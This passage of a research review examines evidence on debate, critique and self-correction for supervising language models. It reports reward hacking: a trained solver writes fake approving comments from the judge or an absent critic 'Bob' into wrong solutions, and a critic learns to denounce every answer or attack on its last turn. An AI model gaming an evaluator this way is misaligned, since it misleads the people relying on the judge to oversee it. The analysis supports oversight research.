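Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that model judges can stand in for people. Model judges can show a larger or smaller advantage for debate than human judges do. In Khan and colleagues' experiment with hidden stories, debate led random consultancy by 22 points with a model judge but only 10 with human judges. In the October experiment, people did better with debate than with consultancy, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Results from model judges are directly relevant to RLAIF, where a model gives the rewards, if the training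 uses a similar judge. They are much weaker evidence about whether debate would help a person supervise an AI system.

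## Has debate training been compared with an equally tuned single-model baseline?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most experiments so far have tested it on models that were not trained on the judge's verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues did train debaters, to argue for assigned answers, and their strongest consultancy baseline closed most of the accuracy gap with debate.

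The closest comparison with ordinary training is a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in which the model chose its own answers and the baseline was standard RLAIF. Debate did better, but it was trained at a lower learning rate than the baseline. The team reports no baseline run at that lower rate, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from having a critic.

### Debate training against ordinary RLAIF

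The model in training was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The problems resembled those of a school mathematics competition, with half used for training and half for validation. The judge model solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The Flash model started slightly below that and soon passed it.

In the baseline, the model writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The reward is the share of votes in favor, so six votes give 0.75. In debate, a critic comments on the solution before the judge votes, and the critic's reward is one minus the solver's. The same model plays solver and critic and learns from both roles. In a third arm, a program compares each answer with the correct one, which gives a rough upper limit on what better judging could achieve.

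| Source of the reward | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (baseline) | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
| Judge after a critique (debate) | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

Kenton and colleagues summarise these results by saying that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap. The gap is the distance between the baseline and training on true answers, so the calculation is

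(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

This ratio is imprecise even if the published error margins are right. Those margins imply standard errors of about 0.5 points for the baseline and debate and 0.7 points for true answers, which give the ratio a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

The team puts the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but warns that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although an easy problem tends to produce several right answers. If this dependence made the true standard errors twice as large as calculated, the probability would be about 93%.

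The method of finding the peaks may also have favoured debate. For each run, the team searched the validation results for the best stretch of training and reported the accuracy on that same stretch, so every peak includes some selection noise. Debate's accuracy stayed near its peak for longer, so the search had more good stretches to choose from. Debate's results were also noisier, because a stretch contained roughly 1,600 scored answers in a debate run and 3,200 in a baseline run, judging by the published margins of error.

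If the baseline had two equally good stretches and debate had ten, all with independent errors, selection noise would add about 0.45 points to the baseline's peak and 1.65 to debate's. Luck would then account for 1.2 of the 2.1 points between them. The actual effect of selection noise could be much smaller, since the number of comparable stretches is a guess. Choosing each peak on half of the validation problems and scoring it on the other half would settle this without any new training. The extra debate run is not a concern, because the team pooled each arm's runs instead of keeping the best one.

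### The baseline's collapse

Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy after the peak. The baseline's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, whereas debate's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. This matters more than the 2-point difference in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

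To track reward hacking, the team measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP*·*TN* − *FP*·*FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)),

where the judge accepts *TP* right and *FP* wrong solutions, and rejects *TN* wrong and *FN* right ones. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. MCC is then about 0.63. If the judge later accepts 69 right and 27 wrong solutions, the solver's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.96 but MCC falls to 0.20. In the experiment, MCC fell steadily in the baseline and held up for much longer in debate.

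The baseline model learned to write comments into its solutions as if they came from the judge or from a critic called Bob, who did not exist in that arm. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and almost all did by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is finished by lunch. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The model assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, so that the only choice is which of letters 1 to 7 remain, and answered 2⁷ = 128. It added remarks in which Bob found no flaws and the judge found the logic clean, and the real judge accepted the answer. But the secretary may have typed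 letter 9 already, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, so the right total is

Σ C(7, *k*)(*k* + 2) = 704, for *k* from 0 to 7.

### The effort in each arm

| | Debate | Single-model baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Runs behind the main result | four: critiques of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, and one run with a different critic's prompt | three random seeds of one configuration |
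| Learning rate | a quarter of the baseline's | no run reported at the lower rate |
| Share of each batch that trained solutions | about half | all |
| Solver's prompt | warns that an opponent, Bob, will look for errors | the same prompt |
| Judge's prompt | asks the judge to consider Bob's critique | describes a debate in which Bob is absent |
| Other variants tried | rebuttals, draws, critics that did not learn | choosing between two solutions, numbered steps |

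Debate also failed in its simplest form. In a separate summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in early runs, before they added the word limit on critiques. The published result therefore compares a repaired version of debate with a baseline that the team had not managed to repair.

The team tried to repair the baseline in two ways. In one, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the better one, in the hope that a right solution would expose a wrong one. The model hacked this judge faster than the ordinary one, even with nearly the same number of judgements. In the other, the model had to write numbered steps of limited length so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the baseline. These failures are evidence that the baseline is hard to improve, but both attempts changed the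 method itself, and neither was a test of whether the original would work better with another learning rate or prompt.

The learning rate could affect the collapse as well as the speed of training. Suppose that, at a quarter of the learning rate, the baseline would go through the same changes four times as slowly. It originally reached the point where 90% of its solutions contained fake comments 30% of the way through training. At the lower rate, it would reach that point at 120%, after the run had ended. Debate's plateau, which covered the last 60% of training, would correspond to only 15% of a run at the baseline's original rate. A slower baseline might have looked stable too. But a lower rate can also change how the model develops, so it might equally have led to a higher peak or to the same collapse.

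The baseline's prompts may have contributed to the way it failed. They described a contest with an opponent, Bob, who existed only in the debate arm, and the model learned to write fake comments from him. Removing Bob from the prompt would remove the obvious character to imitate, but it might not prevent hacking, since the model also learned to use authoritative language, skip steps and declare problems flawed. In debate, where the solver had the same prompt but faced a real critic, Kenton and colleagues did not see these fake comments late in training.

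Other experiments by the team show that the speed of hacking depends on more than whether there is a critic. With a fifth of the training data, the baseline hacked the judge sooner. In another test, the team weakened the judge and told the solver to give convincing wrong answers. The solver spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore this instruction, and then hacked the judge more slowly than the ordinary baseline did. If a deliberately harmful prompt can delay hacking, a well-chosen one might too.

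Some evidence does favour the critic as the explanation. Kenton and colleagues report that a single model trained on a judge's rewards learned to hack the judge in every set-up they tried. When they weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words, debate with one critique kept the judge accurate for longer than the baseline did, and adding a rebuttal helped further. A lower learning rate for debate in general can't easily explain the difference between these two versions of debate. However, the version with a rebuttal used about a third of each batch to train solutions, compared with half for the version without one, so its solver again had less training to learn to hack the judge.

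Debate also had handicaps. With half the batch size and a quarter of the learning rate, it took longer to reach its peak, but that peak was higher. The solver and critic shared one set of weights, so learning one role may have interfered with learning the other. For the main result, Kenton and colleagues averaged over all the word limits instead of picking the best one. Better tuning could therefore increase debate's lead.

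A single-model arm can fail for reasons that have little to do with the method. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examined an influential report that ordinary RLHF teaches models to deceive their evaluators. In the one setting it tested, it traced all of the simulated reward hacking to problems in the original experiment. This does not suggest similar faults in the DeepMind study, where the transcripts contain plain examples of hacking.

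### The runs that would settle it

The most useful missing experiment would train the baseline at debate's learning rate for at least four times as many steps as before. If the baseline's accuracy held steady throughout, the lower rate would be enough to explain debate's stability. If accuracy still peaked and then fell, but later than before, more of the stability would be attributable to the critic. The baseline's peak accuracy would also show whether debate keeps its 2-point lead. Halving the baseline's batch size in one such run would match the amount of solution training in debate.

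In a second set of runs, the baseline would get prompts written for a single model and a penalty for presenting its own comments as someone else's. This would be comparable to the help debate got from its word limit. If the model switched to other tricks and accuracy fell as before, the case for debate would be stronger.

Kenton and colleagues also mention two ways to prevent hacking without a critic. One is constrained optimisation, which limits how far training can move a model from its starting point, and the other is updating the reward model during training. They expect debate to keep working better than these methods as models become more capable, but they did not compare the three.

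### Selection instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used selection to approximate them. Their four-step procedure, nested best-of-N, finds which solution would win if the solver could choose among several solutions and the critic among several critiques.

1. For each question, a model writes 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of each solution.
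2. The judge reads each solution with each critique and gives a probability that the solution is right.
3. For each solution, the team calculates the average probability if the critic draws *m* critiques at random and keeps the most damaging one.
4. Using these averages as scores, the team calculates how often the solution would be right if the solver drew *n* solutions and kept the one with the highest score.

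Because the draws are with replacement, the team can use the formula Dodge and colleagues applied to tuning runs and needs no new samples for different values of *n* and *m*. Some experiments added 20 rebuttals to each critique, which brought the total to about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question.

The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as solver and critic, the weaker Qwen3.6-35B as judge, and 28 questions drawn from LiveCodeBench programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and theorems to prove in the formal language Lean. The baseline selected solutions by the score the judge gave without seeing a critique. Heavier selection made this baseline less accurate on the programming problems, a sign of reward hacking, but raised its accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points.

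Adding a critique generally made solutions more accurate. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs. To check whether the extra text explained these gains, the team let the baseline solver think for up to the length of the longest debate. This improved the baseline on all three task sets. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the baseline with extra thinking did better on the proofs.

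On the programming problems, the team also strengthened the baseline by letting the judge reason before answering. This made the baseline more accurate but changed little else, and the extra rounds of debate still helped more than the judge's reasoning. These controls are good evidence that the critique's benefit didn't come only from using more tokens, though only on two of the task sets.

Making the critic choose its most damaging critique added almost nothing to accuracy. To see how this can happen, suppose the judge scores a wrong solution 0.9 and a right one 0.8, so selection without a critic picks the wrong one. Each solution has two equally likely critiques, which leave the wrong solution at 0.9 or 0.3 and the right one at 0.7 or 0.6. With a random critique, the average scores are 0.60 and 0.65, so selection picks the right solution. If the critic instead draws two critiques and keeps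 the more damaging one, the averages fall to 0.45 and 0.625. The right solution's lead grows, but selection was already picking it, so accuracy stays the same.

Averaging also strengthened the ordinary critic, because each solution's score was the mean over 50 critiques. A follow-up analysis published with the study found that this averaging had a large effect, while choosing harsh critiques mattered little except on programming problems with rebuttals. The baseline without a critic had no comparable averaging in the main tests, where the judge read each solution only once.

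A critique can also be damaging without being correct. In one programming problem, a walker starts at the centre of a tree and moves at random until it has visited every point. For a tree with two branches of length one, the model's formula gave 6 expected steps. The strongest critique gave the correct answer as 4, and the judge's probability that the code was right fell to zero, compared with 0.59 after a weaker critique. The true answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first end and then an average of four to reach the other. The critic had found an input on which the code fails but miscalculated the expected number of steps.

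These results are uncertain because they come from 28 questions, ten of them about programming. If a single programming question went from always wrong to always right, the programming average would rise by 10 points. The broad pattern held with other models and on 30 randomly chosen questions, but the error bars were too wide to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic. Arcadia Alignment also did not test how sensitive the results were to the debaters' prompts. The critic's prompt included an instruction never to concede, so a different prompt might have changed the critiques and the value of selecting among them.

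The finding may be compatible with the DeepMind experiment, although critics that did not learn alongside the solver did no better than the baseline in that experiment's preliminary runs. Choosing among ten or twenty solutions puts limited pressure on the judge, and a fixed critic may be enough to help the judge withstand it. Over a long training run, the solver can learn what a fixed critic misses, so the critic may have to keep learning too. To test this, researchers would need a full training run with a fixed critic and the same learning rate, prompts and word limit as the run with a trained critic.

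### Accuracy can rise while the critic fools the judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a concurrent one by Wells and others, which had a similar design but a different outcome. The solver and critic were both Qwen3-30B, the weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems were the harder ones from the MATH benchmark. The single-model baseline, called consultancy in that work, was again a solver rewarded according to the judge's verdict on its solution. A third arm trained on the true answers.

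With the weaker judge, debate's final result fell between those of the baseline and training on true answers. But the critic learned to denounce every solution in strong language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version where the critic had two turns, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solver can keep improving under such a judge because training compares several solutions to the same problem. Suppose a right solution scores 0.9 and a wrong one 0.5, and harsher critiques reduce these scores to 0.4 and 0. The judge now rejects both, but the right solution still scores 0.4 higher, so training still favours it. If the critiques made the judge reject both with equal confidence, the solver would have nothing to learn from.

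In the DeepMind study, the baseline's accuracy peaked and then fell. In the Qwen experiment, the baseline ended training more accurate than it started, so debate's advantage there was a larger improvement rather than protection from a collapse. However, the Qwen runs lasted only about 100 steps, and the baseline might have collapsed in a longer run. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, which they think is why the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

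The team openly put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the baseline, and was to some extent aiming for a positive result. The comparison used one random seed and had no arm with a fixed critic. When Qwen3-30B itself served as the judge, it already distinguished right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, and the baseline, debate and true-answer runs were no longer clearly separated.

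## When models debate to reach an answer, how much of the gain is extra sampling?

The experiments above used debate to help a judge. In multi-agent debate, a group of models makes several attempts at each question, so the group could beat a single model even if the models' exchanges didn't improve their answers.

### Nine calls and nine votes

Du and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). In the first round, each copy of a model answers independently. In each later round, the copies read one another's answers and revise their own, and they vote at the end. Du and colleagues reported that on six tasks, debate beat single-model baselines, including asking the model to reason step by step or to reflect on its own answer.

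Debate with three copies of a model and three rounds takes nine calls. The natural control is self-consistency with nine samples, which takes the same number of calls but has no exchange of answers. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* that the original paper used only two rounds, so its control would need six samples.

Voting alone can raise accuracy considerably. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6. A majority of nine independent samples is right 73% of the time. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only 27% of the time, because voting raises the probability of whichever answer the model is more likely to give.

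Samples from one model also tend to fail on the same questions, which limits the benefit. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, express this as an effective number of votes,

*n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1)),

where *n* is the number of samples and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.3, nine samples are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and no number of samples is worth more than 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3.

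### Twenty-three small models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) ran the nine-sample control on 23 open-weight models, with 100 questions per task. The table shows average accuracy.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Nine samples and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
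| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three tasks that left room for improvement. It tied with a vote over nine samples on the first three tasks and lost to it by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA (*p* = 0.011). So on average, extra sampling was enough to produce the whole gain.

Part of the gain over one agent may not have required extra sampling. Llama 3.2 3B alone scored 17% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Unreadable answers, or a prompt that asked the lone agent to double-check itself, probably lowered its score. With debate, it scored 49%. Excluding this model would reduce the average gain on MMLU from 6.6 points to about 5.5.

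Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of debate rounds for ten teams of three different models. Average accuracy was 84.6% after one round, 87.2% after two and between 87.0% and 87.5% after three to five. Nearly all of the gain came in the second round, when the models first exchanged answers. But that round also doubled the number of calls from three to six, so this test can't separate the effect of the exchange from the effect of another attempt.

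The transcripts show debaters correcting one another. Agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Voting over independent samples did at least as well without any exchange between agents.

Two hidden faults nearly distorted the comparison, one against debate and the other against voting. Debate transcripts grow with every round, and for five models that write long reasoning, they filled the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. The agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. Debate trailed voting by 1.8 points until the team reran those models with a larger window, which cut the gap to 0.1 points.

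On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, a software fault favoured debate by giving eight reasoning models a tenth of the intended token limit. Independent samples often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, while debaters could finish sooner by building on their peers' answers. With the full limit, debate's 3.2-point lead became a 0.6-point deficit, and neither difference was significant.

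Similar faults may remain in some of the other results. On the harder MMLU-Pro, nine votes with Qwen3.5-9B scored 11 points below a single agent, and debate with Qwen3.5-27B scored 25 points below a single agent. Neither method is likely to lower scores that much by itself.

### Why equal calls are not equal tokens

A debater has to read what the others wrote. Suppose a question has 100 tokens and each answer has 300. Nine independent samples use 900 input tokens and 2,700 output tokens, for a total of 3,600. Three debaters answering over three rounds use the same 3,600, but each also reads three earlier answers in the second round (its own and two others) and six in the third. That adds 3 × (3 + 6) × 300 = 8,100 tokens, for a total of 11,700, or 3.25 times as many as independent sampling.

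Ferreira and colleagues measured almost the same ratio. Debate generated 1.06 times as many tokens as nine samples, but processed 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long. A control with the same total number of tokens could draw about 30 samples. With ρ = 0.3, though, 30 samples would be equivalent to only 3.1 independent votes, compared with 2.6 for nine samples, so the stricter control might not change the result much.

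Rereading also takes up space that a model could use for reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues gave each agent a fixed window that had to hold the question, the other agents' messages and its own reasoning. They tested five models on four tasks, with different window sizes and numbers of agents. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. Voting was better by a statistically significant margin in 57% of settings, and debate in 0.5%. Voting led by 42 points with a window of 1,200 tokens, but by less than one point with 6,000 tokens. The large gaps therefore apply to small windows, and current models often have much larger ones.

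### Controls for revision and longer prompts

Debate might also help because agents get to reconsider their answers, or because longer prompts change those answers for reasons unrelated to the content. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) included a control for each possibility. In every condition, ten copies of a model answered, revised their answers twice and voted.

In debate, each agent saw its own previous answer and those of the other nine. In isolated self-correction, each agent got the same kind of revision prompt but saw only its own answer, so revision alone could not explain any advantage debate had over this condition. In the noise condition, each agent saw reasoning about unrelated problems, so extra text alone could not explain any advantage debate had over noise.

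The table shows accuracy on two sets of questions. GSM-Hard puts larger numbers into school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Hard covers five difficult academic subjects.

| Model and test | One answer | Debate | Self-correction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
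| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Debate scored below self-correction in all six cases, although the two gaps for Llama were not significant. It also used two to three times as many tokens. The worst case was Ministral on GSM-Hard, where agents with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' answers.

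These results are good evidence that reading peers' answers did not help these models, but weaker evidence that it did harm. Five of the six cases used only 100 questions, and the significance tests seem to count each question three times, once per run. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, raising the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 also removed the gap, with debate at 61.7% and self-correction at 60.0%.

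Bertalanič and Fortuna blame much of debate's failure on conformity, reporting that agents adopted their peers' most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. But this measure seems to count every match, even when an agent reached the same answer independently. In the noise condition, where the peers were answering other questions, the rate on MMLU-Hard was still 24–25%, about what chance would produce with four options. Better evidence of conformity is that Qwen's agents agreed more in debate than in self-correction (90% against 82%), while the team was right less often.

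Some of debate's apparent gain over a single answer came from a poor baseline prompt, which told the model to be concise and write at most four lines. With more room and a prompt to work carefully and verify, one Llama agent scored 40.0% on GSM-Hard, slightly more than ten debating agents, and used 1,109 tokens instead of 17,809. One Qwen agent rose from 25.6% to 43.5%, which is over half of debate's gain on that test. Ministral's score fell to 18.7% with the same change.

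Debate was also at a disadvantage, since agents saw only a shortened version of their peers' reasoning and the team used a single revision prompt. In early runs on MMLU-Hard, a limit of 350 tokens per answer cut off 82% of Ministral's answers in the last round of debate. This put debate 26 points behind self-correction, and raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced the gap to 3 points.

No condition used only independent samples, because the self-correcting agents also revised their answers. The experiment therefore separates the effect of peers from the effect of revision, but it doesn't show how well 30 independent votes would have done.

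### Cases where debate or voting wins

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, capped each method at 960 generated tokens per question instead of fixing the number of calls. Voting used three samples. Debate used seven calls, three for each of two agents and one for a moderator that gave the final answer. MuSiQue questions require combining several facts.

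| Model and test | One answer | Three votes | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MuSiQue | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate ranked first only for Llama on MuSiQue. There it typically used 518 tokens per question, compared with 26 for voting, although both had the same limit.

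Ministral's results on GSM8K show how an untuned control can mislead. Debate beat voting by 4.6 points, but voting scored 16 points below a single answer. Hu and colleagues suspect that the sampling temperature of 0.7 was too high for arithmetic, but did not retune it. Debate may have been poorly configured for Llama on the same test, because each agent had only 192 tokens for its first answer.

Debate helped most when all three samples disagreed. This happened on 74 of Llama's 300 MuSiQue questions, where accuracy was 16% with voting and 35% with debate. When the samples were unanimous, the figures were 52% and 51%. A rule that started a debate only after a three-way split beat the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but neither gain was significant. Three different answers leave a vote without a majority, so four more samples might also have helped. Hu and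 colleagues did not run that control, which would have used as many calls as debate.

### The evidence in favour of debate

Debate may also have underperformed because its settings were poorly chosen. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, found that existing debate systems did not reliably beat self-consistency, but that several improved with tuning. Adjusting how readily agents agreed could make debate outperform every other method they tested. They conclude that debate may be harder to optimise rather than inherently worse.

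This is a good reason not to dismiss debate after testing one configuration. But a method that is sensitive to its settings also gains more from tuning, as the earlier calculations showed. Tuned debate would therefore need to beat equally tuned self-consistency. Ministral's arithmetic results suggest that the prompt and temperature can matter a lot for self-consistency too.

Some forms of debate that few people have tried may work better. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, reports that most researchers adopted the same narrow design by convention. In that design, every agent reads every other agent's answer word for word, and the group usually votes at the end.

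Debate could instead mix different models, since copies of the same model may add little to one another's answers. Ferreira and colleagues tested 80 teams of three different models, comparing debate with nine votes, three from each model. Voting scored 1.0 point higher, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 1.6, and 0.9 points higher on a second set of questions. Debate scored 0.4 points higher in teams made up only of strong models and 2.8 points higher on MMLU in one kind of five-agent team, but these were two of about 30 comparisons, so chance could explain them. Weak teams that debated often scored much higher than their best member, but voting produced that benefit too.

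Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had agents cooperate by sharing truthful information instead of trying to win or reach agreement. With pairs of different models, this protocol consistently beat earlier forms of debate on tasks such as finding errors. This shows that the design of a debate matters, but it is not evidence that the protocol beats voting.

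Wunderlich and colleagues make the most direct claim for efficiency. They tested 34 configurations of several methods, using Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. A single step-by-step answer scored 64.3%. At best, self-consistency scored 68.7%, with ten samples, and debate scored 70.0%, with four agents and two rounds. Mixture-of-agents, in which successive layers of models combine the previous layer's answers, reached 71.4%.

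Debate's lead of 1.3 points is 13 questions, and each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than those margins suggest, because every method answered the same questions. But the team also used those questions to choose the best configurations, so the scores include selection noise. The tuning was fairly similar across methods. All of them used the same temperature, and the team took each method's prompts from the paper that introduced it. But the search varied both the number of agents and the number of rounds for debate, and only the number of samples for self-consistency, so debate had more chances of a high score by luck. Debate's lead is therefore weak evidence that it is better, and the 2.7-point lead for mixture-of-agents is somewhat stronger evidence for that method.

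Wunderlich and colleagues estimated computing time, a measure that also favours debate more than counting tokens does. Their formulas and hardware figures imply that writing a token takes roughly 12 times as long as reading one. In the worked example above, debate would take about 1.2 times as long as nine samples, although it processes 3.25 times as many tokens. Which measure is fairer depends on whether a user pays for tokens or for computing time.

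### What this means for judged debate

These results don't show that judged debate fails, because it is supposed to help a supervisor catch errors that voting would miss. Voting works when a model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. A model that is consistently mistaken or deceptive could give the same wrong answer nine times, and a vote would select it.

Debaters also don't have to persuade each other for a judge to learn from their arguments. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) ran debates on 50 opinion questions, and models ended with the choice they had started with in 92–97% of comparisons. If the same happened on questions with right answers, multi-agent debate without a judge would have little chance to improve accuracy.

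Experiments on judged debate also need to control for extra attempts, but the repeated votes should come from the judge, as they did in both arms of the DeepMind training experiment. Debate's lead in that experiment did not come from giving the judge more votes, although the debate arm did use extra computation to write the critiques.

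## How much of the benefit of critique is a better prompt or another attempt?

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a single critique helped judges almost as much as a full debate. But a critique can raise scores for reasons that have little to do with finding flaws, and those reasons depend on how the critique is used, so each use needs its own control. When a model revises its own answer, the revision prompt may explain the task better than the first prompt did. When a person reads a critique, they look at the answer a second time. When a critic picks the best of several answers, it uses computation that could have produced more answers.

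| Use of the critique | Matching control |
|---|---|
| A model revises its own answer | the same instructions in the first prompt, and as many fresh answers as the revision takes calls |
| A critic helps a judge | a second look with the same time, tools and evidence, but no critique |
| A critic selects among answers | a vote over as many answers as the whole budget allows |

### An instruction missing from the first prompt

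*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest case of unequal prompts. It re-examined Self-Refine, a method by Madaan and colleagues in which a model answers, comments on its answer and revises it. One task gave the model 20 to 30 words and scored its text on how many of them it included. The first prompt didn't say that the text had to include them all. The feedback prompt asked which words were missing, so the model got this requirement only when it revised.

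Huang and colleagues added one sentence to the first prompt, telling the model to write a reasonable paragraph that included all the words.

| Words covered | First answer (1 call) | After revision (7 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Original first prompt, as published | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| Original first prompt, rerun | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| First prompt with the requirement | 81.8% | 75.1% |

In the rerun, one call with the repaired prompt beat seven calls with the original by 20.7 points. The new sentence also asked for a paragraph, while the old prompt's examples were single sentences, and a longer text has room for more words. Revision then lowered the score from 81.8% to 75.1%. Huang and colleagues had kept Self-Refine's revision prompts, which were designed for the old format, and this may partly explain the drop. The published gain clearly depended on a poor first prompt, but revision might do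 better with prompts adapted to the new first prompt.

### Revision that stops at the right answer

Other reported gains depended on knowing the correct answers. Researchers checked each response against the correct answer and asked the model to revise only the wrong ones, so revision could never make a right answer wrong. Huang and colleagues repeated this, then let the models decide whether to change their answers. The table shows accuracy after up to two rounds of revision.

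| Model and test | First answer | Known answers stop revision | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Guessing could explain most of GPT-3.5's gain on the common-sense questions, which have five options. Someone who knows the first choice was wrong and guesses twice among the remaining four will find the right one half the time. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 75.8 + 24.2/2 = 87.9% without any reasoning about the question.

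The drop to 41.8% also partly reflects the prompt, which was to find problems with the answer and so implied that there were some. Huang and colleagues tried three feedback prompts with GPT-4 Turbo. With the most neutral one, a request to verify the answer and explain, accuracy fell by only 0.5 points on each test after two rounds, or one question in 200.

### Models trained to reason

Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length and correct themselves before they answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests whether models recover from mistakes in their own reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, scored 57%, and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 91%. But appending the word "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's score to 90%, so it already had most of the ability and needed only a prompt to use it.

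Newer models also gain more from a separate revision step. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found the largest gains on satisfiability problems, in which the model looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Revision raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 60.7% to 82.9% and that of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong on these problems, compared with up to 13.25% on harder general tests. The strongest models gained little. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong.

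The baseline in this study was a single answer, so a second attempt might have helped as much as revision did. If two attempts failed independently and a program kept whichever satisfied the formula, Flash Lite would score 1 − 0.393² ≈ 84.5% and Haiku 94.1%, both slightly higher than with revision. Mistral Large would score 57.3%, lower than the 65.0% it reached with revision. Real attempts tend to fail on the same problems, so two attempts would score lower in practice than these estimates, and revision may have an advantage here.

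*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared up to eight successive revisions with the same number of independent answers, with no limit on how long the models could think. On 30 competition mathematics problems, a vote over independent answers beat revision. The prompt "Please re-answer" also beat one that asked the model to find and fix problems in its answer, which suggests that asking for a critique added nothing to the extra attempt. On programming problems, the two prompts did about equally well.

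The longer prompt does not seem to be the reason. When Gu and colleagues put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before programming questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy stayed at 61–63%. But models given their earlier answers reasoned less and often repeated those answers, sometimes word for word.

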